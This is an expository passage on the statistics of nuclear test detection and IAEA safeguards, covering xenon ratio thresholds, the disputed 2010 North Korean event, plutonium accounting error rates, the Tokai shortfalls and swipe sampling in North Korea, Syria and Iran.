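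The data centre flags samples in which one of four ratios exceeds a fixed threshold. Liu, Kunkle and colleagues calculated how these ratios would change after an explosion that used uranium-235 (*Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening*, 2024).

| Ratio | Current threshold | Suggested threshold | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
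| Xenon-133m to xenon-131m | 2 | 10 | 155 | 56 | 13 |
| Xenon-133 to xenon-131m | 1,000 | 500 | 2,410 | 1,840 | 1,240 |
| Xenon-133m to xenon-133 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Xenon-135 to xenon-133 | 5 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.009 | Almost 0 |

They concluded that two of the current thresholds do not work. The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 falls below 0.3 in less than a day, and the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 falls below 5 within two days. Since a plume may take several days to reach a station, debris from a real test could easily be below both thresholds when it arrives.

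The current flags also produce false alarms. At the station in Charlottesville, Virginia, more than 5% of routine samples exceeded the threshold for the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133. But when Liu and colleagues plotted that ratio against the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m, all the samples fell on the civilian side of the dividing line. Combining ratios is less effective for isotope plants, which irradiate uranium briefly and process it quickly, so their xenon is fresh, like xenon from a test. Gheddou and Kalinowski warn that the ratios and concentrations of xenon from these plants can resemble those from a test.

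### Linking a sample to a place

To find out where a sample came from, analysts use weather records to simulate the movement of the air. For each possible source and time of release, the model calculates a dilution factor, M:

concentration at the station = amount released × M

If the dilution factor M is 10⁻¹⁶ per cubic metre, a reading of 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre implies a release of 10 trillion becquerels, which a large isotope plant could emit in a day. If M is ten times larger, the implied release is ten times smaller. A model can show that air from a test site reached the station, but the same air may have passed over several reactors. De Geer cautions that analysts cannot use a map of dilution factors to identify the most probable source unless they have some independent idea of how much was released.

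Analysts can also run the calculation forwards, from civilian plants to the station. *Noble Gas Anomaly Detection Methods Considering Civilian Backgrounds* (Sarathi, 2025) proposes checking whether typical emissions from known plants could plausibly explain a detection. Such checks will matter more as newer samplers, which are more sensitive and sample more often, pick up more civilian xenon.

Analysts could estimate a plant's contribution more accurately from its measured emissions than from typical ones, and plant operators could volunteer the measurements. Suppose a station records 1.2 millibecquerels and a plant upwind normally contributes anything from zero to 1.5. Analysts cannot tell whether the reading needs another explanation. If the operator's chimney monitor shows that the plant should have contributed 1.1 that day, the plant accounts for nearly all of the reading, and analysts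 avoid a false alarm. If the plant was shut, the whole 1.2 is unexplained and could have come from a test.

A government could try to hide a test by overstating its isotope plant's emissions, much as the Soviet Union could have misreported the yields of calibration explosions. Other stations downwind would provide a partial check, because a large release should also appear in their samples.

### North Korea's announced tests

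North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, yielded only about 0.9 kilotons, and some experts initially doubted that it was nuclear. Xenon detections near the Korean border and in northern Canada resolved the question. The Canadian station, at Yellowknife, was more than 7,000 kilometres away and often recorded larger amounts of xenon from civilian sources. Analysts could still connect its readings to the test because seismologists had established when and where the explosion took place. An atmospheric transport model starting from that time and place predicted roughly the amount of xenon the station measured, and predicted its arrival time to within a day.

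The second test, on 25 May 2009, was about five times as large, but no station detected xenon from it. Experts generally accepted that it was nuclear because of its size and because the first test had been nuclear. De Geer argues that the lack of xenon should not have surprised anyone, since the test site was deep and the North Koreans could have learned from the earlier leak.

After North Korea's third nuclear test, on 12 February 2013, the station at Takasaki in Japan recorded a small amount of xenon-133 within ten days, but such readings were common there. The clearer detection came nearly two months after the explosion, according to De Geer's article in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). Even then, the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m was normal for Takasaki. Liu and colleagues found that the samples stood out only when they considered the concentrations of both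 isotopes together.

In all three cases, North Korea had announced the test and seismologists had located it. Radionuclide analysts were checking an existing explanation, which is much easier than starting with an odd sample and working out what caused it.

### The disputed test of May 2010

In mid-May 2010, four stations near North Korea detected unusual isotopes, although seismologists had reported no explosion. Okinawa in Japan recorded barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140 for about a week, and Ussuriysk in Russia recorded traces of lanthanum-140. Neither station had detected these isotopes before, and by the time De Geer wrote, they had detected them again only after the Fukushima reactor accident. Geojin in South Korea recorded xenon-133 and four times as much xenon-135, and Takasaki in Japan recorded xenon-133. *The Case of the 12 May 2010 Event in North Korea* classes several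 of the International Monitoring System (IMS) detections as level 5. In Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, De Geer, then at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, said that none of the experts who looked at the data could explain them.

His case for a nuclear test rests mainly on the barium. It forms from xenon-140, which has a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so after five minutes only about one part in four million of the xenon remains. The barium appeared without the iodine and tellurium that normally accompany it, so the xenon must have escaped within seconds through something that held back the other elements. De Geer argued that an underground explosion would do this, with the surrounding rock acting as the filter. Reactors release their gases too slowly, and a serious accident would have released iodine as well.

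The ratio of lanthanum to barium can also date the event, because lanthanum builds up as barium decays. De Geer dated it to 11 May, give or take about a day. The date depends heavily on calibration. Without a 23% correction for gamma rays that strike the detector simultaneously, the start of his estimated interval would move more than three and a half days later.

The xenon was harder to explain. De Geer expected from the other isotopes that the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 at Geojin would be about 0.20 for a uranium device or 0.65 for a plutonium one. The measured ratio was below 0.08. He suggested that an April test in the same cavity had left extra xenon-133 behind. North Korea announced on 12 May that it had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April. Takasaki had found xenon-133 but no barium, so De Geer also had to assume a separate, later release.

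He later proposed that cooling rock had trapped some of the elements from which xenon forms, altering the mixture that escaped. In 2015 he called the two-test theory "my biggest mistake from a credibility point of view", though he still considered it a reasonable hypothesis at the time. Each added assumption makes the theory fit more of the data, but the fit then proves less, because a theory with enough adjustable releases could match many different patterns. The barium evidence depends less on these assumptions.

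Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, tested the claim with transport models and xenon calculations. De Geer says this work ruled out the alternatives. That strengthens the case, but ruling out every known source does not rule out an unknown one, as with the unexplained signals from the Vela satellites.

### The search for an explosion

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched recordings from an open station in northeastern China for the days De Geer had proposed, using the signals of known North Korean tests as templates, and found nothing. They concluded that no ordinary, unmuffled explosion above about a ton occurred near the test site on those days. Richards warned in State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University publication, that "there could be consequences to a false alarm—you could start a war."

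Three years later, Zhang and Wen's *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010* reported a tremor about nine minutes after the end of the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. Using closer Chinese stations, they placed it within a kilometre of the 2009 test, estimated its magnitude at 1.44 and classified it as a nuclear explosion of about three tons. The isotopes had suggested an approximate date before anyone found the seismic signal, so the two seemed to corroborate each other in a way that is missing for the 2020 tremor near Lop Nor.

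The value of that match depends on how often similar tremors occur. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the May signal but found a similar one from the test site area on 6 June, with no isotopes detected alongside it. The two were about 25 days apart. If similar tremors occurred at that rate, one would fall within De Geer's revised 54-hour window by chance about 9% of the time. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, but a chance match would not be extraordinary.

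Kim, Richards and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* that the tremor looked like an earthquake. They trained a statistical classifier on 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions, using the relative strengths of P and S waves at four frequencies. It classified all 24 correctly, and they calculated an error probability of 0.57%. When they applied it to recordings of the May tremor from other stations, it classified the tremor as an earthquake, as did a simpler version using Zhang and Wen's own measurements. Kim's group also placed the tremor farther from the 2009 test, at 4 to 10 kilometres.

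The 0.57% figure depends on the assumption that the readings follow bell curves with the same spread for earthquakes and explosions. Even if the classifier identified 12 out of 12 new explosions correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues also found that such a classifier can transfer poorly between networks. When they trained one on a temporary network and applied it to the original station, it mistook about half of the earthquakes for explosions. When they applied the original classifier to the temporary network, it got all the earthquakes right but misclassified two explosions. They blamed poor recordings and too few known events, and described their conclusion about the May tremor as preliminary.

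*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test* (2025) used recordings from the same regional network as Kim and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. It placed the tremor within two kilometres of the 2009 test and classified it as a small explosion. The study found that the best way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes varied with the station, the size of the event and the background noise, and it recommended calibrating each station separately. Separate calibration addresses a weakness in the earlier work, but the disagreement shows how much the classification depends on the choice of reference events and method.

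The estimated yields are also difficult to reconcile. De Geer calculated that the later xenon release alone represented about 20 tons of fission, and he thought the full yield might be around 100 tons. That explosion would have to be muffled by a factor of about 35 to look like Zhang and Wen's three tons. A large cavity could do this, but Kim and colleagues note that muffled explosions normally have stronger P waves relative to S waves than ordinary explosions do, and they found the reverse. An off-centre explosion might produce stronger S waves, but they found little experimental evidence of this and did not see the expected pattern at low frequencies.

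Other evidence has not settled the matter. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) judged the satellite images inconclusive and noted that news of North Korea's fusion announcement appeared more than seven hours before the tremor. De Geer disputed that timing but accepted that the announcement was the weakest part of his case.

The tremor could have been an earthquake, which would leave the barium at Okinawa unexplained, or an explosion, which could have been chemical. The isotopes make a small nuclear test a serious possibility, but the evidence falls well short of the certainty the International Court of Justice has required for grave charges. Kim and colleagues suggest that conflicting radionuclide and seismic evidence could justify an on-site inspection once the test ban treaty is in force, but North Korea has not signed it.

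## Nuclear material accounting at the IAEA: error rates agreed in advance

The IAEA chooses its error rates for civilian nuclear material before inspectors measure anything, whereas scientists who studied the suspected North Korean test of May 2010 had no agreed rule for how strong the evidence needed to be. Because the IAEA's rates are set in advance, anyone can calculate how large a loss must be for inspectors to detect it from a plant's accounts. At the largest plants, that loss is many times the amount needed for a bomb.

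### Putting numbers on "timely detection"

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA bases its agreements with them on a 1972 model text called INFCIRC/153. The stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes, but the text does not define "timely" or "significant".

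The IAEA gave that task to a standing group of outside technical experts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) reports that the group worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 recommended values for four quantities. The table compares the group's guidelines with the IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022).

| Quantity | Advisory group's guideline | 2022 glossary |
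|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity: roughly enough material for one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The same |
| Detection time: how quickly inspectors should discover a diversion | About as long as it takes to turn the material into bomb parts | No single figure; conversion takes 7–10 days for metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium |
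| Detection probability | 90–95% | Commonly 20%, 50% or 90% when inspectors sample items |
| False-alarm probability | Below 5% | A small value, such as 1% |

The IAEA accepted the 1977 figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, so they did not bind any state and were easy to revise. The glossary has no legal status, and its 1% false-alarm rate is only an example. IAEA statisticians have continued to use a 5% rate in published calculations, and most of the examples below also use 5%.

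Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. He points out that the IAEA aimed to detect diverted plutonium metal within a month, although it estimated that a state could make bomb parts from the metal in 7 to 10 days. He considers either period too short for diplomacy to stop the state.

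### Testing for missing material

Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, so even one missing assembly needs an explanation. A plant that dissolves fuel or presses powder into pellets has to measure its material instead. From time to time, usually once a year, its operator takes an inventory and calculates the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

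Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. Its books should then show 600 kg. If the operator measures only 560 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. Someone may have taken the plutonium, but it may also be stuck inside equipment, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. MUF can also be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained material.

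To judge whether 40 kg is suspicious, analysts combine all the measurement errors into a standard deviation for MUF, written σ. If nothing is missing and they have estimated σ correctly, MUF should follow a bell curve centred on zero. As with xenon samples, a decision threshold of 1.645σ then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards by the amount missing. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the threshold, its centre must be another 1.645σ higher:

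loss detected with 95% probability = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33σ and the detectable loss to 3.97σ. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) also uses the formula in reverse, to find the σ needed to detect a given loss. To detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant needs a σ of no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg.

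Meeting the promised false-alarm rate also depends on how well analysts know σ, which they have to estimate from past measurements. Burr, Bonner and colleagues examined this problem in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, for the related test that compares an operator's figures with an inspector's. In one of their examples, analysts have ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections, and errors vary as much between inspections as within them. A threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations then has only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of keeping it there, analysts would have to raise the threshold to 2.94, which would make them miss more real discrepancies.

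### Why large plants miss the target

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium. The glossary lists an expected measurement uncertainty of 1% for closing the plutonium balance at such a plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so a 1% uncertainty is about 80 kg. The table shows the test applied to this plant, to the same plant with better measurements, and to a plant a tenth of the size. The calculations use one test a year and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

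| Plutonium processed in a year | Measurement uncertainty | σ | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 kg | 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |
| 8,000 kg | 0.75% | 60 kg | 197 kg | 7% |
| 800 kg | 0.5% | 4 kg | 13 kg | 64% |
| 8,000 kg | 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 95% |

At the large plant with 1% uncertainty, the annual test would raise an alarm 6% of the time if 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, were missing, and 5% of the time if none were. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the test result is weak evidence of whether someone has taken that much. To meet the target, the operator would have to measure about 33 times more precisely.

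Critics conclude that the IAEA cannot safeguard such plants adequately. In the working paper *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) put the detectable loss at a large plant at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly below the 263 kg in the table, probably because they assume a little less plutonium in the fuel. They object that when the IAEA could not meet its original goal, it adopted a weaker one based on what its instruments could detect. Meeting such a goal helps show whether a plant measures as well as it should, but it does not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

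An accident in England showed how accounting performs when material goes missing. A pipe at the THORP reprocessing plant leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. The company's safeguards staff noticed the discrepancy in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and finding the leak took another month. Accounting worked better than the plant's safety detectors, several of which were faulty. But accounting still took months to reveal a loss of almost 24 significant quantities that nobody was trying to hide.

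### Faster accounts, seals and cameras

Defenders of safeguards reply that the IAEA does not rely on an annual balance alone. Operators can close balances more often, a practice called *near-real-time accounting*. Less plutonium then passes through the plant between balances, so each balance has a smaller σ.

Suppose σ at the large plant shrinks in proportion to the amount processed, and analysts raise the threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%. A weekly balance would have a σ of about 1.5 kg and would detect the sudden removal of 8 kg about 98% of the time. A monthly balance would have a σ of nearly 7 kg and would detect the same removal about 8% of the time. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also found weekly balances sufficient to detect a sudden diversion of this size.

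The calculation ignores errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant, which affect every balance. A full inventory at a large plant takes about a week, so operators cannot stop to take one every week and must use instruments that measure material in tanks and pipes during operation. Kuperman and colleagues report that one such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. They also describe a 2001 paper in which THORP's operator and European inspectors called near-real-time accounting there "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accounting system had not been designed to track material that quickly.

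Frequent balances are also much less effective against a slow diversion than against a sudden one. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances at a small plant, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for the whole year. When a diverter took three monthly standard deviations of material in the final month, the best practical test detected it 80% of the time. When the diverter instead took 0.3 standard deviations every month, a slightly larger loss over the year, the best practical test detected it only 13% of the time, and a test designed for that exact schedule detected it only 15% of the time.

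A single annual test is more likely than monthly tests to detect a diverter who removes material slowly, on the schedule that best avoids detection. Burr and colleagues still value frequent accounting because it is much better at catching sudden losses. They add that a diverter could also reduce the chance of detection by taking half of a significant quantity in each of two years, but would have to wait longer for the material.

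A diverter who hides a theft within the measurement error still has to get the plutonium out of the building. Seals on tanks can reveal unauthorised withdrawals, and cameras can record movements of spent fuel. Kuperman and colleagues accept that these measures help, but point out that inspectors cannot seal or film every pipe, valve and pump.

The detection probability of seals and cameras is also difficult to calculate, as Bonner and colleagues acknowledge. If seals and cameras had an independent 80% chance of exposing an 8 kg diversion, adding the annual balance would raise the total only to 81%. Nearly all of the assurance would then come from measures without a well-established error rate. The defenders may be right that the combined system is strong, but the IAEA cannot demonstrate this with the kind of calculation it uses for MUF.

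### Checking items at random

The MUF test assumes honest records. An IAEA statistical manual (1982) states the basic assumption that accounting data are free of mistakes and describes steps to check it. An operator who removed 8 kg from storage but still listed it there could keep the MUF at zero. To catch this, inspectors measure some items themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures.

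They decide how many items to check with the formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of similar items and β is the risk inspectors are willing to accept of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of items the operator would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors round n up to a whole number.

Suppose a store contains 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. To take 8 kg, an operator would have to empty at least four cans, so D is 4. To have a 90% chance of selecting at least one emptied can (β = 0.1), inspectors must check 88 cans. A 50% chance would require checking 32 cans, and a 20% chance only 11.

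These probabilities hold only if the inspectors choose at random. If they always checked the 88 cans nearest the door, an operator who knew this could safely take plutonium from the others. With a random draw, any four cans the operator empties have the same 90% chance of including one that the inspectors check. Knowing the formula, the sample size and the inspectors' past choices doesn't improve the operator's odds. The inspectors also don't need to predict how a cheating state would behave, because the probability comes from their own draw. They must obtain the operator's inventory list before revealing their choices, or the operator could change the records to match.

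The operator could also take a little from many cans instead of emptying a few. Removing 40 grams from every can would yield 8 kg. Every can in the sample would then be short, but only by 2%, which a quick radiation measurement might miss. Inspectors therefore check many items with a simple instrument and a few with a more precise one. The detection probability depends on both the chance of selecting an altered item and the chance of recognising it.

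The usual calculations assume that a diverter takes the same amount from each altered item. Researchers from the IAEA and American institutions tested this assumption in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) and found "significant complexity" in how well measurements detect partial removals. A stated detection probability of 90% may therefore be too high if the diverter chooses amounts that the instruments measure poorly.

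The timing of visits matters for the same reason. The glossary lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection as a way to conceal a diversion. Suppose the evidence of a prohibited activity lasts for ten days. If inspectors come on a fixed date each month, the operator can complete the activity between visits. If they instead make 12 visits a year on random dates without warning, there is a 28% chance that at least one will fall within those ten days. Random visits require the inspected state to agree to admit inspectors at short notice.

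### Uncertainty in the legal text

Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of inspectors' work is a statement of the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each accounting area over a given period, including its "limits of accuracy". Inspectors are not asked to declare that a plant has lost nothing. The IAEA glossary interprets the limits of accuracy as the upper and lower ends of a confidence interval.

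For the plant in the earlier example, with a MUF of 40 kg and a σ of 80 kg, limits of two standard deviations would run from −120 to 200 kg. This range would be consistent with both no loss and a loss of 25 significant quantities. A government could see from the limits how little the measurement had ruled out, whereas a report that the plant had passed its test would not show this.

Paragraph 19 leaves the political decision to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states. The Board may act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, and it can then report the matter to the UN Security Council, among others. It does not have to prove that the state diverted material, let alone made a weapon. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency treated a similar inability to verify Soviet compliance as a reason to call a violation likely.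 The safeguards text avoids that mistake by making the inability to verify a ground for action in itself.

Taken literally, the rule could make any state with a large reprocessing plant a candidate for referral, since accounting alone can never rule out the loss of 8 kg at such a plant. But the text leaves room for judgement, because the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply more. In practice, the Board has not based findings of non-compliance on an unexplained discrepancy in the accounts alone.

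### The plutonium shortfalls at Tokai

Japan had two large discrepancies at its nuclear complex in Tokai without being accused of diverting plutonium. One was at a plant that mixed plutonium and uranium oxides into reactor fuel. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, operators noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where they handled it. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg.

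The operator had developed a way to measure the residue without opening the gloveboxes, but its imprecision contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg of the 69 kg. That is more than the significant quantity of 8 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, these measurements could not show with 95% confidence that nobody had taken that much.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the residue directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, publicised the shortfall in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, recovered plutonium and replaced old equipment at a cost of about $100 million. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg, but not below 8 kg. Finding most of the missing plutonium took more than two years after the shortfall became public, compared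 with a detection goal of one month.

The larger discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which had operated since 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than its spent fuel was estimated to contain. That was more than 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later, Japan revised the unexplained amount to 59 kg.

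| Japan's explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded in high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the spent fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so analysts can calculate the loss if they know how much was there and when. The amounts in waste and cladding are much harder to measure, and Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan arrived at such precise figures. The glossary also warns that a diverter could use unverified waste discards to bring the MUF to a desired value. The revised account was plausible, but it relied partly on waste entries, which inspectors would need to verify in a suspicious case.

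Whether the remaining 59 kg is alarming depends on the type of measurement error. The plant had processed roughly 7,000 kg of plutonium over about 25 years. If its measurements were 1% off in the same direction every year, the total error would be about 70 kg, enough to explain the shortfall. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would largely cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of about 14 kg in the total. The shortfall would then be more than four standard deviations from zero, far too large to attribute to chance. As with Soviet test yields, interpreting the result requires knowing the systematic error as well as the random error.

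The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diversion in either case. Japan generally cooperated with inspectors, despite the dispute over the gloveboxes, and the agency had safeguards besides the plants' accounts. A government that already considered Japanese diversion very unlikely could reasonably attribute the shortfalls to residue, waste and measurement error. The same shortfall in a state that had hidden nuclear material before would justify more suspicion, because the base rate of diversion would be higher.

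## Uranium particles and findings of non-compliance: North Korea, Syria and Iran

The plutonium shortfalls at Tokai amounted to several bombs' worth but led to no accusation against Japan. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, inspectors started from much smaller quantities, often particles too small to see, and the IAEA's Board of Governors eventually found all three states in non-compliance. The particles were signs of possible undeclared nuclear work, and the state's response when questioned about them often decided the outcome.

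### What a swipe can establish

Inspectors collect particles by wiping walls, ducts and equipment with squares of very clean cotton. The method, called *environmental sampling*, works because even a well-sealed plant leaks traces of what it processes. The IAEA has collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. A mass spectrometer sorts these atoms by weight to measure the particle's *enrichment*, the proportion of its uranium that is uranium-235. This is 0.7% in natural uranium and about 90% in weapons-grade uranium. Rarer isotopes, impurities and the particle's shape can also show how the uranium was produced and whether it has been inside a reactor.

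Laboratories analyse the cloths in two ways. In *bulk analysis*, they dissolve a whole cloth and measure the average composition of everything on it. This is more sensitive to small total amounts but can conceal a mixture. If a cloth held 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 60%, the average would be 0.77%, barely above the natural level. In *particle analysis*, technicians measure particles one at a time. If they picked 100 of the 1,000 at random, they would have a 10% chance of including the enriched one. They can improve this chance by first bombarding the sample with neutrons, which makes particles containing fissile material leave visible tracks.

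With such small quantities, contamination is a serious risk. The IAEA and its laboratories guard against several kinds of error.

| Possible error | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The cloth was already dirty | Staff assemble the kits in a clean room, and laboratories can test an unused cloth, known as a blank |
| Inspectors brought particles from another site | The team swipes its own hands and clothing before going in |
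| Someone swapped or altered the sample | Inspectors bag each cloth separately and document who has custody of it |
| A laboratory was biased for or against a country | The IAEA removes the country and location from the label |
| The instrument was wrong | Technicians calibrate it with reference materials of known composition |
| The laboratory made a mistake | The IAEA includes disguised test samples and can send another swipe from the same area elsewhere |

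According to the IAEA, the laboratories are in countries including Russia, the United States, Brazil and Japan. Qualifying a new one takes two to five years, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, so the agency cannot quickly add one that a suspicious government would prefer. Inspectors take several swipes of each area, and the IAEA can keep spares in case of a dispute. A spare in the agency's own archive helps to answer a charge of laboratory error, but answering a charge of tampering would also require a duplicate under the accused state's seal.

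These precautions can establish that a particle was on a particular surface, but not when it arrived or who brought it. With swipes, the more likely mistake is to draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement, whereas a false alarm in a test for missing plutonium usually comes from measurement error.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea opened its nuclear complex at Yongbyon to the IAEA in May 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990. Inspectors checked this account by taking swipes from equipment and samples of the plutonium and waste.

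Analysts can measure americium-241 to work out when plutonium was separated. Reprocessing removes the americium-241, which then builds up as plutonium-241 decays. There are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. The samples pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but they should have given the same date if all the plutonium had come from one run. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium.

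The measurements could not show whether North Korea had left a few grams of plutonium out of its declaration or enough for a bomb. Waste from the earlier runs would probably have provided the answer, and American satellite images appeared to show two waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise. North Korea replied that the IAEA's analysis was wrong and that the sites were military facilities unconnected with nuclear work.

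In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, asked for a *special inspection* of both sites. The agency can request one when it considers a state's information and explanations inadequate. North Korea refused. IAEA officials then showed the satellite images to the Board in a closed session, and the Board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors.

North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accused the agency of serving the United States, whose intelligence the agency had used. On 1 April the Board found, by 28 votes to 2 with four abstentions, that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that the country had diverted no material. China and Libya voted against. China wanted to keep talking to North Korea and opposed taking the matter to the Security Council.

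The swipe samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was probably false, but inspectors could have learned how far off it was only by inspecting the sites it had closed to them. They never carried out the special inspection, so they never established how much plutonium North Korea had in 1992.

### Syria, 2008–2026

IAEA inspectors visited al-Kibar, in Syria's Dair Alzour province, in June 2008, nine months after Israel bombed the building there. Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors' swipe samples still contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared.

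President Bashar al-Assad's government said the site was a conventional military base, according to The Jerusalem Post. The government suggested that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. Analysts could test this because munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has much less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA found that the particles' composition made the missiles an unlikely source.

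Natural uranium does not prove that a building was a reactor. The IAEA also considered satellite images, the building's size and water supply, and photographs released by the United States that appeared to show a reactor under construction. In May 2011 it concluded from all this information that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had given inspectors no further access to al-Kibar and had not provided the documents they wanted. The IAEA (2025) later restated its assessment.

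The following month, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, which was a reason not to act on the finding but did not explain the uranium.

More evidence came only when Syria began to cooperate. In 2024 the IAEA took samples at three locations connected with al-Kibar. Samples from one contained many particles of natural uranium, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). Assad fell that December, and the new government later granted full access. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about another site, where inspectors found roughly 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation,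 none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reports that 55 tonnes of this was in fuel rods made in Syria.

Excavation at al-Kibar exposed a cooling system "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to an IAEA report quoted in the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). On 9 September 2026 the Board ended its finding of non-compliance by consensus. The agency still described the building as "very likely" a reactor, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. An American research institute told AFP (2026) that the full extent of the project and of North Korea's help remains unclear.

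The discovery of the fuel is a rare chance to check a probabilistic finding against strong later evidence. One success cannot show how often the IAEA is right when it calls something "very likely", but this one greatly weakens the argument that American and Israeli intelligence had misled the agency about al-Kibar. It also shows how much the refusal had delayed an answer, since the question had been open for 18 years and took only a few weeks to resolve once Syria declared the fuel.

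### Iranian particles with an innocent explanation

In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran, although Iran had declared no such material. This suggested a secret effort to make bomb fuel. Iran said the particles came from imported second-hand parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The IAEA needed reference samples from Pakistan, which had supplied the parts, to check Iran's explanation. Pakistan had no obligation to provide them, but in 2005 it let the agency take swipe samples from similar components. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

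The particles had therefore raised a false alarm about Iran producing highly enriched uranium. But the investigation also revealed that Iran had failed to report enrichment experiments and imports of nuclear material, and the Board found it in non-compliance over such failures later that month.

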